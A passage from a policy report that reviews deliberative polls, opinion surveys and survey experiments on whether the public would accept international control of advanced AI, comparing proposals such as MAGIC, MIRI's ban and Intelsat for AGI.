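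This pattern doesn't prove that the briefings were biased, because many participants tried chatbots for the first time around the event and may have found them useful. They also turned against some practices that would be convenient for a company, such as using past conversations without telling the user. As a further protection against bias, outside academics and nonprofits vetted the agents forum's materials. But all six sponsoring companies stood to gain from public acceptance of agents, so adding sponsors did not remove that shared interest.

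Governments founding MAGIC would have a similar interest in a poll about it. They could share control of the agenda with states that would have no vote in the project, and let those states add questions. Indonesia, for example, might want to ask whether outsiders should be able to dismiss the director, a question the founders might prefer to leave out.

### People who did not take part

Lafont argues against citizens' assemblies that people who missed the discussion have no reason to defer to those who took part. This objection also applies to deliberative polls, despite their larger samples. If support for a treaty rises from 40% to 60% among 500 participants, it is still about 40% in the rest of the country when the poll ends.

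Participants in both of Meta's American forums became more positive about AI, although Americans as a whole apparently became more negative between the two. In 2023, the share of participants who saw AI's impact as positive rose from 50% to 54%. In 2025, when Stanford recruited a new American sample and used a somewhat different survey, the share rose from 38% to 47%.

Fishkin accepts that a small sample can't educate a country. Organizers often broadcast parts of the event so that others can follow the arguments. *Deliberation Day* (2004), by Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, proposes a national holiday on which all American voters could discuss the issues before a presidential election. This would answer the objection much better than broadcasts, because the voters themselves could deliberate. For a worldwide decision on AI, however, it would add billions of discussions to a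 referendum that is already too slow.

### Judging a regime nobody has seen

Participants in a poll on MAGIC would also have to judge an institution that doesn't exist. Participants in the wearables forum considered AI glasses today and in an imagined future ten years away, when many people wore them. After deliberation, 86% of American participants wanted users to control what the glasses captured today, and 83% wanted this in the imagined future. The answers may be similar because participants held a stable value, or because they pictured the future as much like the present. MAGIC, a secret laboratory with a monopoly on superintelligence, is harder to imagine than glasses.

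People don't learn much about the technology in a weekend either. At the same forum, the share of Americans who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. Like legislators, participants would still need expert advice on where to set a training limit.

Deliberative polls are better suited to questions about power. Participants could compare MIRI's two-member council with the weighted votes in Intelsat for AGI, or say what evidence governments should need before using force. Organizers could also describe a failure, such as the United States seizing the project, and ask whether participants would still support it. If the final treaty differed from the briefing on any of these points, the poll would not show that informed people supported the new terms.

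### From commission to result

Preparations for a poll in many countries probably take several months. In November 2022, *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (Meta, 2022) announced the 32-country forum a month before it took place, but the organizers probably needed longer than that to find research partners and translate the materials. They used lessons from Meta's smaller pilot on climate misinformation, held earlier the same year, so the larger forum took less than a year to prepare.

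Results from the forums have come out about four to seven months after the events. Stanford's reports on the October 2023 and October 2024 forums each appeared the following April. Meta had published findings from the November 2025 agents forum by mid-March 2026, and Stanford's report on wearables followed in June.

If preparation takes four to eight months, a poll in many countries would take eight to fifteen months in total. A poll commissioned on December 5, 2026, would produce results between August 2027 and March 2028. Organizers could save several months by publishing the basic percentages within weeks of the event and the detailed analysis later. They wouldn't have to wait for governments to finish a treaty, because the MIRI and Forethought drafts are already detailed enough to compare in a briefing.

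## Opinion polls on international control of AI

An opinion poll asks a sample of people for their views without first giving them time to study the issue. Pollsters have asked about AI many times, mostly about regulation in general. A few questions come close to asking whether an international body should run the most advanced systems, but nearly all the respondents to those were American.

### Whom Americans would trust with advanced AI

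The closest question is from a survey by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report the answers of 2,000 US adults, weighted to match the population. The interviews took place in March and April 2025, more than a year before Sargent and colleagues published the paper in July 2026. Respondents considered the development of increasingly capable AI systems and were asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" They chose one of seven answers, listed in random order:

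- a foreign government
- a multinational partnership
- a public-private partnership
- private firms
- the US government
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

The most common answer was "none of the above", so fewer than half of all respondents can have chosen a multinational partnership. The survey therefore doesn't show that most Americans want one to run advanced AI. Among those who chose a type of organization, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support.

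Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could also mean distrust of everyone on the list, which would be worse for MAGIC. The paper's statistical analysis gives some support to the first interpretation. People who cared less about American leadership in AI were more likely to answer "none of the above" than to choose anything else, which would make sense if they had thought little about the subject.

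The term "multinational partnership" is broad enough that it could describe MAGIC, Intelsat for AGI or a joint venture between an American company and a Dutch one. People can also trust a partnership more than the alternatives without wanting it to be the only organization allowed to train advanced AI.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of the same respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it ten. Since 78% gave six or more to the importance of monitoring the most capable systems, at least half the sample must have rated both that highly.

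Many respondents apparently saw no conflict between American leadership and a multinational partnership, since those who valued American leadership more were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Perhaps they imagined a partnership that the United States would lead, as it would lead Intelsat for AGI with 52% of the equity. Respondents who worried more about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but not clearly more or less likely to choose a multinational partnership. MIRI's draft, which gives China a veto, might therefore be less popular than support for a "multinational partnership" suggests.

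Measured support for American leadership in AI also depends on the response scale. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 considered such leadership extremely or very important, and another 34% considered it somewhat important. The total of 77% is close to RAND's 72%, but a journalist could fairly report either "most" or "fewer than half", depending on whether the "somewhat important" answers are counted.

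The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, sponsored a survey of 2,000 US adults, which the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents read descriptions of "Expert-level AI", which resembles AGI, and "Superhuman AI", which resembles superintelligence, then said who should decide whether and how to develop each. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that they favored international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations, with technology companies fourth.

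This question is better evidence of support for international decision-making than the RAND question, because it is about making decisions, not just operating the systems. But an "international scientific organization" sounds like a body of researchers, and people who trust scientists may not want an institution that can cut off a country's supply of chips. Respondents who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can already do preferred instead to leave the decision to technology companies.

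### When cooperation has a cost

Unlike the previous two surveys, one by Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit funded by philanthropists, told respondents what the United States would have to give up. Forbes Tate Partners questioned 2,036 people online from January 29 to February 4, 2026. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 83% supported slowing the development of AGI until people understood the risks better. When respondents had to choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control of its own path, 49% chose coordination and 41% national control. Republicans were the only group to prefer national control.

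Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when the question specified that the United States would have to cede control. Every plan for centralized AI governance would require the United States to cede some control. Even under Intelsat for AGI, it would promise not to train the largest models without the project's approval. So 34% is probably the best available estimate of American support for such a plan before any campaign for or against it.

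The 34% figure is still only a rough guide. Within one survey, support for coordination instead of full US control differed by 15 points from support for coordination that costs the US some control, though the two are nearly the same. This may be partly because the forced choice made respondents pick a side. Support might be above 34% if the question described a particular treaty, with a stated benefit and Chinese obligations in return, and below 34% if it mentioned China's veto.

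### Oversight, a slowdown or a ban

American support for AI oversight is high regardless of who conducts the poll. In September 2026, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This downside did not deter respondents as the one in Fathom's question about control did, perhaps because they thought companies would bear it.

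The AI Policy Institute, an American organization that does research and polling on advanced AI, tested how much such results depend on wording. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it reports results for eight questions about federal oversight. Some questions offered an alternative, while others only asked for support or opposition. Support averaged 67%, ranging from 59% for having the federal government test leading models for threats to national security to 78% for compulsory standards instead of no regulation.

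Support for a ban was much less stable and depended on the alternative offered. The institute described a temporary ban on any system more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved such systems safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The 42-point difference in support for the ban was well outside the survey's margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

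Other recent polls fit this pattern. In September 2026, Data for Progress surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Voters supported the bill by 68% to 25%, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. At the end of that month, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

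| Survey | Date | What respondents considered | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | A pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, for or against | 68% |
| Bryson Gillette | October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven, for or against | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette | September 2026 | Companies building superintelligence, for or against | 58% |
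| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |

The rows are not exactly comparable because the proposals differ. But the two lowest figures both come from questions that offered a moderate form of caution. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development, not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an October AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control.

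Together, these surveys are strong evidence that most Americans want AI development to be slower and more closely supervised. Many of the 68% would probably settle for standards, so that figure is not a mandate for a ban. The 21% figure doesn't prove that the public rejects a ban either, since most voters preferred one to having no rules.

Opposition to companies building superintelligence is also ambiguous. Someone might oppose it because they think nobody should build superintelligence, which is MIRI's position, or because they think a public body should build it instead, which is closer to the idea behind MAGIC. The 58% could include many people who would vote on opposite sides in a referendum on either plan.

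### Outside the United States

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, is the widest survey to include a question on international rules for AI. It covered 47 countries, including China, India, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa. Three in four respondents expected international laws and regulation. This was the most popular form of regulation in most countries, and at least 60% supported it in every country surveyed.

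This result is weak evidence of support for any particular treaty, though it is encouraging for anyone who wants one. Respondents could endorse several kinds of regulation at once, and between 64% and 76% endorsed each kind, including governance by the AI industry itself. "International laws" could mean a privacy standard or MIRI's ban. In India, only 48% agreed that AI needed regulation, yet at least 60% supported international laws to regulate it. Some Indian respondents must therefore have supported international laws without agreeing that AI needed regulation, which suggests that they were reacting to each phrase separately.

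Respondents also had to be online. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of data on AI, notes that the survey's Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. A Nigerian farmer without a phone would also be subject to an international AI body, but is much harder to survey.

The opinion chapter of the AI Index has no question about an international body. Its closest figures show which governments people trust to regulate AI. In a 2025 survey by Ipsos, a polling company, an average of 54% of people across 30 countries trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, ranging from 81% in Singapore to 31% in the United States. Pew asked Americans a similar question that year, about regulating AI effectively, and 44% expressed trust. The 13-point gap between the two US figures is a reason not to treat either as the true level, though the surveys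 also differed in method.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) measured trust in several powers to regulate AI across 25 countries, with face-to-face interviews in countries such as India, Indonesia and Kenya. According to Stanford HAI, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The median gives Greece as much weight as India, just as the UN General Assembly gives each country one vote.

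These figures are unfavorable for MIRI's Executive Council, whose two members, the United States and China, are the less trusted powers. People might still trust the two countries to restrain each other even if they would trust neither alone, but nobody appears to have polled them on this.

Surveys find more support for international cooperation in general, especially in poorer countries. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) reports that 55% of people across 34 countries wanted their country to cooperate on global challenges even if that meant compromising some national interests. The share was 81% in India, 72% in Kenya and 71% in Nigeria. Like Fathom's, this question includes a trade-off, but it doesn't specify which interests would be compromised, and it isn't about AI. An Indian who would compromise on fishing rights might still refuse to let the US and China decide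 which models India could train.

Support for international institutions can also change within a few years. *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (Hope and Damluji, 2026) describes an annual Ipsos survey of more than 22,000 people in 31 countries. Agreement that international institutions should be able to enforce solutions on issues like the environment rose in 2026, after public support for cooperation had declined for several years. A treaty that relied on a favorable poll from one year could lose that support the following year.

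Interest in AI is spreading. The British firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria, Indonesia and Vietnam. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of migration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. People who are concerned about AI are more likely to form an opinion about who should control it, but the poll doesn't show what they would think.

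### Who has not been asked

No survey described above asked people in China, India or any African country whether an international body should decide who may build advanced AI. RAND, the Future of Life Institute and Fathom asked the closest questions, but they polled only Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. Chinese respondents have answered general questions about regulation, but a question about giving up control of Chinese AI would be politically sensitive, and some people might hide their real views.

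Even the general surveys leave out several large countries. Neither the Melbourne survey of 47 countries nor Pew's survey of 25 included Pakistan, Bangladesh, Russia, Ethiopia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By UN estimates, these five countries have about 823 million people, more than the nine proposed founders of Intelsat for AGI combined.

The differences in subject matter between the polls are just as important. A respondent may want oversight without wanting a ban, or want a ban without wanting foreigners to enforce it. The table separates four views that a phrase like "public support for global AI control" can conflate.

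| What people might support | Best evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of advanced AI | 59–86% in US polls; 70% in 47 countries say AI needs regulation | Strong in the US, fairly strong elsewhere |
| Slowing or stopping development | 77% of Americans want one or the other; 21–68% support some form of pause or ban | Strong for a slowdown in the US, weak for a ban, thin elsewhere |
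| An international body with authority over AI | 49% of Americans prefer coordination to full US control, but 34% support cooperation if the US must cede control | Weak in the US, almost none elsewhere |
| One project with a monopoly | No direct question in these surveys | None |

In an AI Policy Institute poll, 55% of American voters supported coordinating with allies on standards. This result does not belong in the third row, because allies can agree on a testing standard without creating an institution or giving one any power. The Melbourne survey's answers on international laws are more relevant, but they also concern rules rather than an institution.

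Support for the proposal in one row of the table does not imply equal support for the proposal in the next. Suppose 80% of people want oversight, 60% of those would accept an international body to provide it, and half of those would accept a monopoly. Only 24% of the population would support the monopoly (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5). These numbers are invented, but the real percentages would have to be very high for a majority that wants oversight to yield a majority for MAGIC.

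### Opinions formed on the spot

People will answer poll questions about things they have never considered. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents about the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. They were probably guessing from the name, and a respondent who hears "multinational partnership" for the first time may do the same.

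Many Europeans have no settled view even of AI itself. The polling company Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries, according to Social Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of respondents gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. If those people don't yet know whether AI is good for them, a poll on the voting rules of an AI project would mostly record first impressions.

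People can also agree with proposals that contradict each other. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. In the same group, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so at least a few respondents must have supported both. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever the interviewer suggests, which is a reason to trust forced choices more than lists of appealing statements.

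Settled opinions can also change when circumstances do. According to the University of Melbourne and KPMG, the share of people who thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks fell from 72% in 2022 to 55% in 2024 in India, and from 71% to 44% in Brazil. Those respondents may have had good reasons to change their minds, since AI itself changed a great deal in those two years. But a body whose only claim to authority was the 2022 result would have lost its majority in Brazil by 2024.

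### From support to authority

Someone who wants to set up MAGIC quickly might argue that formal procedures exist to discover what people want. On this view, if a good poll shows that 70% of the world wants a single project, a treaty or referendum would only confirm the result, at great cost and perhaps too late.

The main weakness of this argument is that votes and treaties can bind people as well as reveal their preferences. If 80% of a building's tenants say in a survey that they would like a doorman, the landlord has learned something useful but cannot add the doorman's wages to their rent, because none of them agreed to pay. Respondents to an AI poll have likewise agreed to nothing. They know that their answers bind nobody, so they have no reason to study the question, and the billions of people outside the sample have not taken part at all.

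Pollsters could tell respondents in advance that the result will take effect, which would give them a reason to think harder. But the poll would then be a vote by a random sample, and like a citizens' assembly, it would first need a treaty or referendum to give it authority over everyone else.

Whoever writes the questions would also hold much of the power. After the AI Policy Institute's survey, an official could have accurately announced either that 63% of voters wanted a ban or that 66% rejected one in favor of standards. Referendum questions can be slanted too, but opponents can contest a referendum's single question before anyone votes, whereas a government can commission ten polls and publish only the one it likes.

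Polls nevertheless have large advantages over the other mechanisms in speed and in the number of countries they reach. Focaldata's *Public support for principles of international cooperation across 34 countries* (2026) describes a survey of 35,339 people that took 16 days, from July 21 to August 5, 2026. The company published a briefing note on August 24. The 34 countries, which include China, India, Nigeria and Kenya, have about 65% of the world's population. If a group of governments published a draft AI treaty in January 2027, a similar survey could measure by March what people in those countries thought of it.

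Such a survey could expose a false claim of consent. If the founders of Intelsat for AGI announced that people around the world accepted American leadership of the project, Pew's finding that a median of only 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively would already count against that claim. A new poll that asked about the project by name and found 30% support under several fair wordings would make the claim very hard to defend. Polls are better at exposing false claims of consent than at establishing consent, because support for a project could vanish when its drawbacks became clear, while opposition that persists under friendly wording is likely to be real.

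If the Japanese parliament approved the Intelsat for AGI treaty while a poll showed that 60% of Japanese people opposed it, Japan would still be legally bound. But the poll would be a sign that the public might not see the treaty as legitimate, and the next government might win election by promising to leave. Sargent and colleagues defend their research on similar grounds, arguing that even well-designed oversight may meet resistance if the public distrusts the institution that provides it.

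### A test for "strong public buy-in"

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that proposed prohibiting superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people signed it before the end of the year. The statement made scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" conditions for lifting the prohibition, but it did not define buy-in or name anyone to judge whether the public had given it.

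The signatories did not call for public buy-in before the prohibition is imposed, although enforcing a ban by MIRI's methods would also mean exercising power over everyone. Setting a higher standard for building superintelligence than for waiting is reasonable because building it may be irreversible, but the people subject to a ban would still have a claim to be asked about its enforcement.

A poll could measure buy-in, since buy-in is a matter of what people think. The signatories, or a government that adopted their policy, could require all of the following:

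- The question describes an actual project, including who would build the system, who would control it and what range of risk specialists estimate.
- Pollsters ask it in countries with at least 80% of the world's people. Adding the ten most populous countries that Focaldata left out would just about achieve this.
- Supporters and opponents each write versions of the question. Average support is at least 60%, and no version falls below half.
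- The result holds in a majority of the countries as well as in the combined total, so that China and India cannot decide alone.
- A second survey at least six months later gives a similar answer.

The exact thresholds are debatable, but the standard can be met. American support for federal oversight of AI would pass the wording test, since it averaged 67% and never fell below 59% across the AI Policy Institute's eight questions. Support for international coordination on AGI would fail it, because it drops to 34% when the question mentions ceding control.

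A proposal to build superintelligence now would fail by a wide margin if put to the US public. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% of adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Those who said never made up 30% of all respondents. At most 36% could have supported going ahead under current conditions.

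That result could change if scientists reached a consensus on safety, since about a third of adults objected only to building the technology before then. Support could reach 70% if all of them, and everyone else outside the 30%, came to favor building it. Broad public support is therefore possible in principle, but it would probably have to follow the scientific consensus, and pollsters could not measure it in advance by asking people to imagine that the problem had been solved.

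People who find a chatbot useful have not necessarily agreed to superintelligence, though AI companies might claim that wide use of their products shows buy-in. Many Americans use AI every week and still want its developers to slow down. In China, 69% of respondents to the Melbourne survey thought that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, but this does not mean they agreed to superintelligence either.

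A poll result that passed every part of the test would show that the public was willing to have superintelligence built, but it would not authorize anyone to build it. Governments that had imposed a prohibition would still have to lift it through the same kind of legal act that had created it. They would have a good reason to do so if the result passed, and their opponents would have good grounds to stop them if it did not.

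## Survey experiments on which procedures people accept

Survey experiments can test whether people would like an AI treaty more if governments adopted it differently. A poll on a finished treaty could show only whether people liked it. In these experiments, researchers randomly show people different descriptions of an institution or a decision and compare the answers. Most concern existing bodies such as the UN, or decisions within one country, and very few concern AI.

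### How the experiments work

In the simplest survey experiments, researchers tell one group a single fact, such as that the UN holds certain meetings in public, and tell another group nothing. Both groups then rate their confidence in the UN. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, a difference in ratings too large to be chance must come from being told the fact.

A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Each respondent sees two invented bodies side by side and chooses one. A comparison of two AI bodies might look like this:

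| | Body 1 | Body 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Is the only body allowed to train advanced AI | Licenses companies to train advanced AI |
| Who decides | All member countries vote | The United States and China |

Someone who picks Body 1 might like the equal vote or might like the monopoly, and a single answer can't show which. Over thousands of pairs, however, each kind of power appears equally often with each way of deciding. Suppose respondents chose the four possible bodies at these rates:

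| | US and China decide | All members vote | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses companies | 52% | 68% | 60% |
| Is the only developer | 32% | 48% | 40% |
| Average | 42% | 58% | 50% |

In these invented results, letting all members vote raises a body's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points, and giving the body a monopoly lowers it by 20. Equal voting would therefore make up for most of the monopoly's unpopularity.

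Respondents had to choose one body from each pair, even if they would rather have had neither, so the average is always 50%. The 48% for a monopoly with equal voting therefore doesn't show how many people would accept one. To measure that, many researchers also ask people to rate each body separately.

### What raises confidence in international bodies

Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy raises the question of whether an AI agency could win public confidence through good results without good procedures. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested how procedures and results each affect confidence, using a 2016 survey of about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Respondents read one favorable sentence about the UN's work on security or climate, or about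 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. They then rated their confidence in the organization from 0 to 10.

| What the sentence was about | Type | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Results | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Results | 0.38 |
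| Effective problem-solving | Results | 0.37 |
| An equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.26 |

Both procedures and results matter, and neither clearly matters more. The effects are modest, since a rise of 0.5 is equivalent to half the respondents moving up by one point. But each effect came from reading a single sentence, and the largest is about the size of the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF among respondents who were given nothing to read.

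A later experiment added power to the list of features. Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, a chapter in their 2023 book *Legitimacy Politics*, describes a May 2019 conjoint experiment in which about 4,100 Germans and Americans compared hypothetical organizations and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 9.

| Change in the organization | United States | Germany |
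|---|---|---|
| "Extensive" instead of "limited" power over member countries | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Public instead of confidential information about decisions | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| Citizens, and not only powerful countries, have a say | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| Benefits all countries equally instead of favoring some | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| Solves most important problems instead of few | +0.29 | +0.39 |

Extensive power lowered confidence, but secrecy lowered it more than twice as much. The secrecy result counts against MAGIC's secret laboratory, and the result on participation counts against MIRI's two-member Executive Council. On these figures, giving citizens a say could more than make up for the confidence a body loses by being powerful. The experiment did not test whether a body that kept its research secret could gain confidence by publishing its budget and votes.

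The founders of an AI body could choose its rules from the start, whereas the IMF and the UN developed theirs over decades. Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022), in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, tested that kind of choice by asking people to compare versions of the UN that differed in nine ways. Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations* reports that 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States took part in 2019. They wanted the UN to keep or increase its authority, and favored adding a second chamber, preferably one that citizens elected directly.

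In all six countries, the least popular option was to make UN decisions binding only on states that voluntarily accepted them. Treaties work in roughly this way, so respondents apparently wanted to bind states against their will more often than international law does. They were less willing to do so when their own country stood to lose. According to Democracy Without Borders' *International survey*, people in China, Russia and the United States on average wanted to keep the existing Security Council vetoes, while people in the other three countries were much less keen on them. An AI treaty that gave the United States and China special votes might divide the public in the same way.

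### World government

The political scientist Farsan Ghassim has also studied support for a world government, a more ambitious idea than any of the AI proposals. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. Each person read one version of a proposal for such a government and said whether they supported it.

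| Version | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Limited to global issues, such as climate and peace | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

Either detail alone raised support by nearly 20 points when countries were weighted equally, but adding the second raised it by only two or three more. Both may have worked by easing the same fear of an all-powerful world state. If so, a narrow mandate might reassure people about an AI body nearly as well as elections would, and it would be much easier to arrange.

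The United States was the only country in which no version had majority support. Each description also listed only attractive features, so support might drop if the question mentioned drawbacks, such as taxes or soldiers to enforce the rules, as with cooperation on AI in Fathom's poll.

### An experiment on AI

In the experiment closest to this report's subject, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people or promote innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

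Respondents were about 12 points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, but only about three points more likely if it was international, and about three if governments wrote the rules. The three effects were roughly additive, so a national rule that aimed at safety would beat an international rule that aimed at innovation by about nine points. People seem to care more about what AI rules are for than about who makes them. This helps MIRI's ban, whose whole purpose is safety, more than Intelsat for AGI, which would also be a race to build the technology.

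People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, strongly so for warfare. Neither result helps the case for MIRI's ban, which depends on both countries. In Ghassim and Pauli's study, a majority of Chinese respondents had supported at least one version of world government, so support for global institutions in general evidently doesn't guarantee support for international control of AI.

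Lundgren and Tallberg did not describe a monopoly, a ban on training or the use of force. Even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that respondents found most of the proposals acceptable. They might have found MAGIC much less acceptable.

### Whether losers accept the result

The experiments described so far concern standing institutions. Others test how people react to a decision they had no part in, as most of the world would have to do after a treaty or a citizens' assembly.

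In a series of experiments reported in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues compared the effects of fair procedures and favorable outcomes. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but liking the outcome was by far the strongest influence. A participant in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of AI tools for group decisions, said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy".

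People who disagree with a decision seem to accept it more readily if it was made by referendum than by a political party or an expert committee. Emanuel Towfigh and colleagues (2016), in *Do Direct-Democratic Procedures Lead to Higher Acceptance than Political Representation?*, told Germans that one of these three had made a decision. On issues that respondents considered important, they accepted the referendum more readily, especially if they disagreed with the result. On unimportant issues, the procedure made no difference. Superintelligence would presumably count as important, at least to people who have heard of it.

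In *Conditional legitimacy*, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues (2019) described hypothetical referendums on European Union membership to Norwegians, who were more willing to see the result followed if turnout was high, the majority was large, or their own side had won. A world referendum that passed with 51% on a low turnout might therefore persuade few of its opponents to accept the result, even if every government had agreed in advance to honor it.

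Citizens' assemblies carry a different risk because they can lower political support if the government rejects their recommendations. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) tested this in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, an experiment with 3,102 Belgians. Compared with decisions that politicians made alone, political support was higher when the government adopted all of an assembly's recommendations and lower when it rejected them. France's climate convention ended in similar disappointment. If governments convened a global assembly on MAGIC and then ignored it, they could do the project more harm than good.

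People may also hesitate to let an assembly decide for all humanity. *SETI and Democracy* (2020) describes a poll of 2,000 British adults on how to decide whether to contact an alien species. Of these, 11% chose an assembly of randomly selected adults. This was an ordinary poll, and many respondents had probably never heard of such assemblies, so it is weak evidence of how they would react to one that had done its work well.

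An invented example compares the effects of procedure and outcome on acceptance. Suppose 60% of people favor an AI treaty, and 90% of supporters and 40% of opponents would accept it as binding. Total acceptance would be 70% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4). If a referendum raised acceptance among opponents to 50%, the total would be 74%. If negotiators instead improved the terms until 70% favored the treaty, the total would be 75% without a referendum. The referendum would raise acceptance about as much as converting a quarter of the opponents, so founders should not expect a vote to make unpopular terms widely accepted.

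No experiment appears to have tested whether people would accept an AI treaty they opposed if it were approved by a parliament, a referendum, a citizens' assembly or the UN. One could be run within months, but it would need a large sample. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two mechanisms requires about 1,570 opponents of the treaty for each. If 40% of respondents opposed it, testing all four mechanisms would require almost 16,000 people in every country, more than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed across seven countries.

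### From climate and trade to a monopoly on AI

In Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg's experiment, five of the six sentences raised confidence in the IMF, but only two raised confidence in the UN's work on security, and none raised confidence in its work on climate. The groups for each organization were smaller, so the experiment may have missed some real effects. Two of the explanations they consider have opposite implications for AI.

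One explanation is that people demand more of organizations with more power. The IMF can impose hard conditions on a government that needs a loan, while the UN climate body has little authority over anyone. If this is right, people would demand more of a monopoly on advanced AI than of any institution in these studies, and openness and a public voice would matter more than the measured effects suggest. The other explanation is that people excuse a body's procedures when they approve of its mission. Few would oppose preventing human extinction, so people who believed in the danger might tolerate a secretive council of two.

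If the second explanation is right, founders could rely on the public's tolerance only as long as the fear lasted. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who thought AI was risky favored safety more strongly than people who did not. If a ban held for ten years without a disaster, the public might see less danger and begin to ask why two governments were still in charge.

The size of the effects may not carry over either. "Extensive power over member countries" lowered confidence by about 0.2 points, but respondents probably pictured something like the European Union rather than an organization that could bomb a data center or that alone possessed a superintelligence. The direction of the findings on openness and participation is more reliable, because it was the same in several countries and for organizations with different purposes.

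### Acceptance and the right to rule

All these experiments measure perceived legitimacy based on what respondents are told. Reading that citizens have a say in an organization raises respondents' confidence in it, whether or not the statement is true. MAGIC could therefore gain the same half a point by presenting a powerless advisory panel as giving citizens a say, at least until people learned that the panel had no power.

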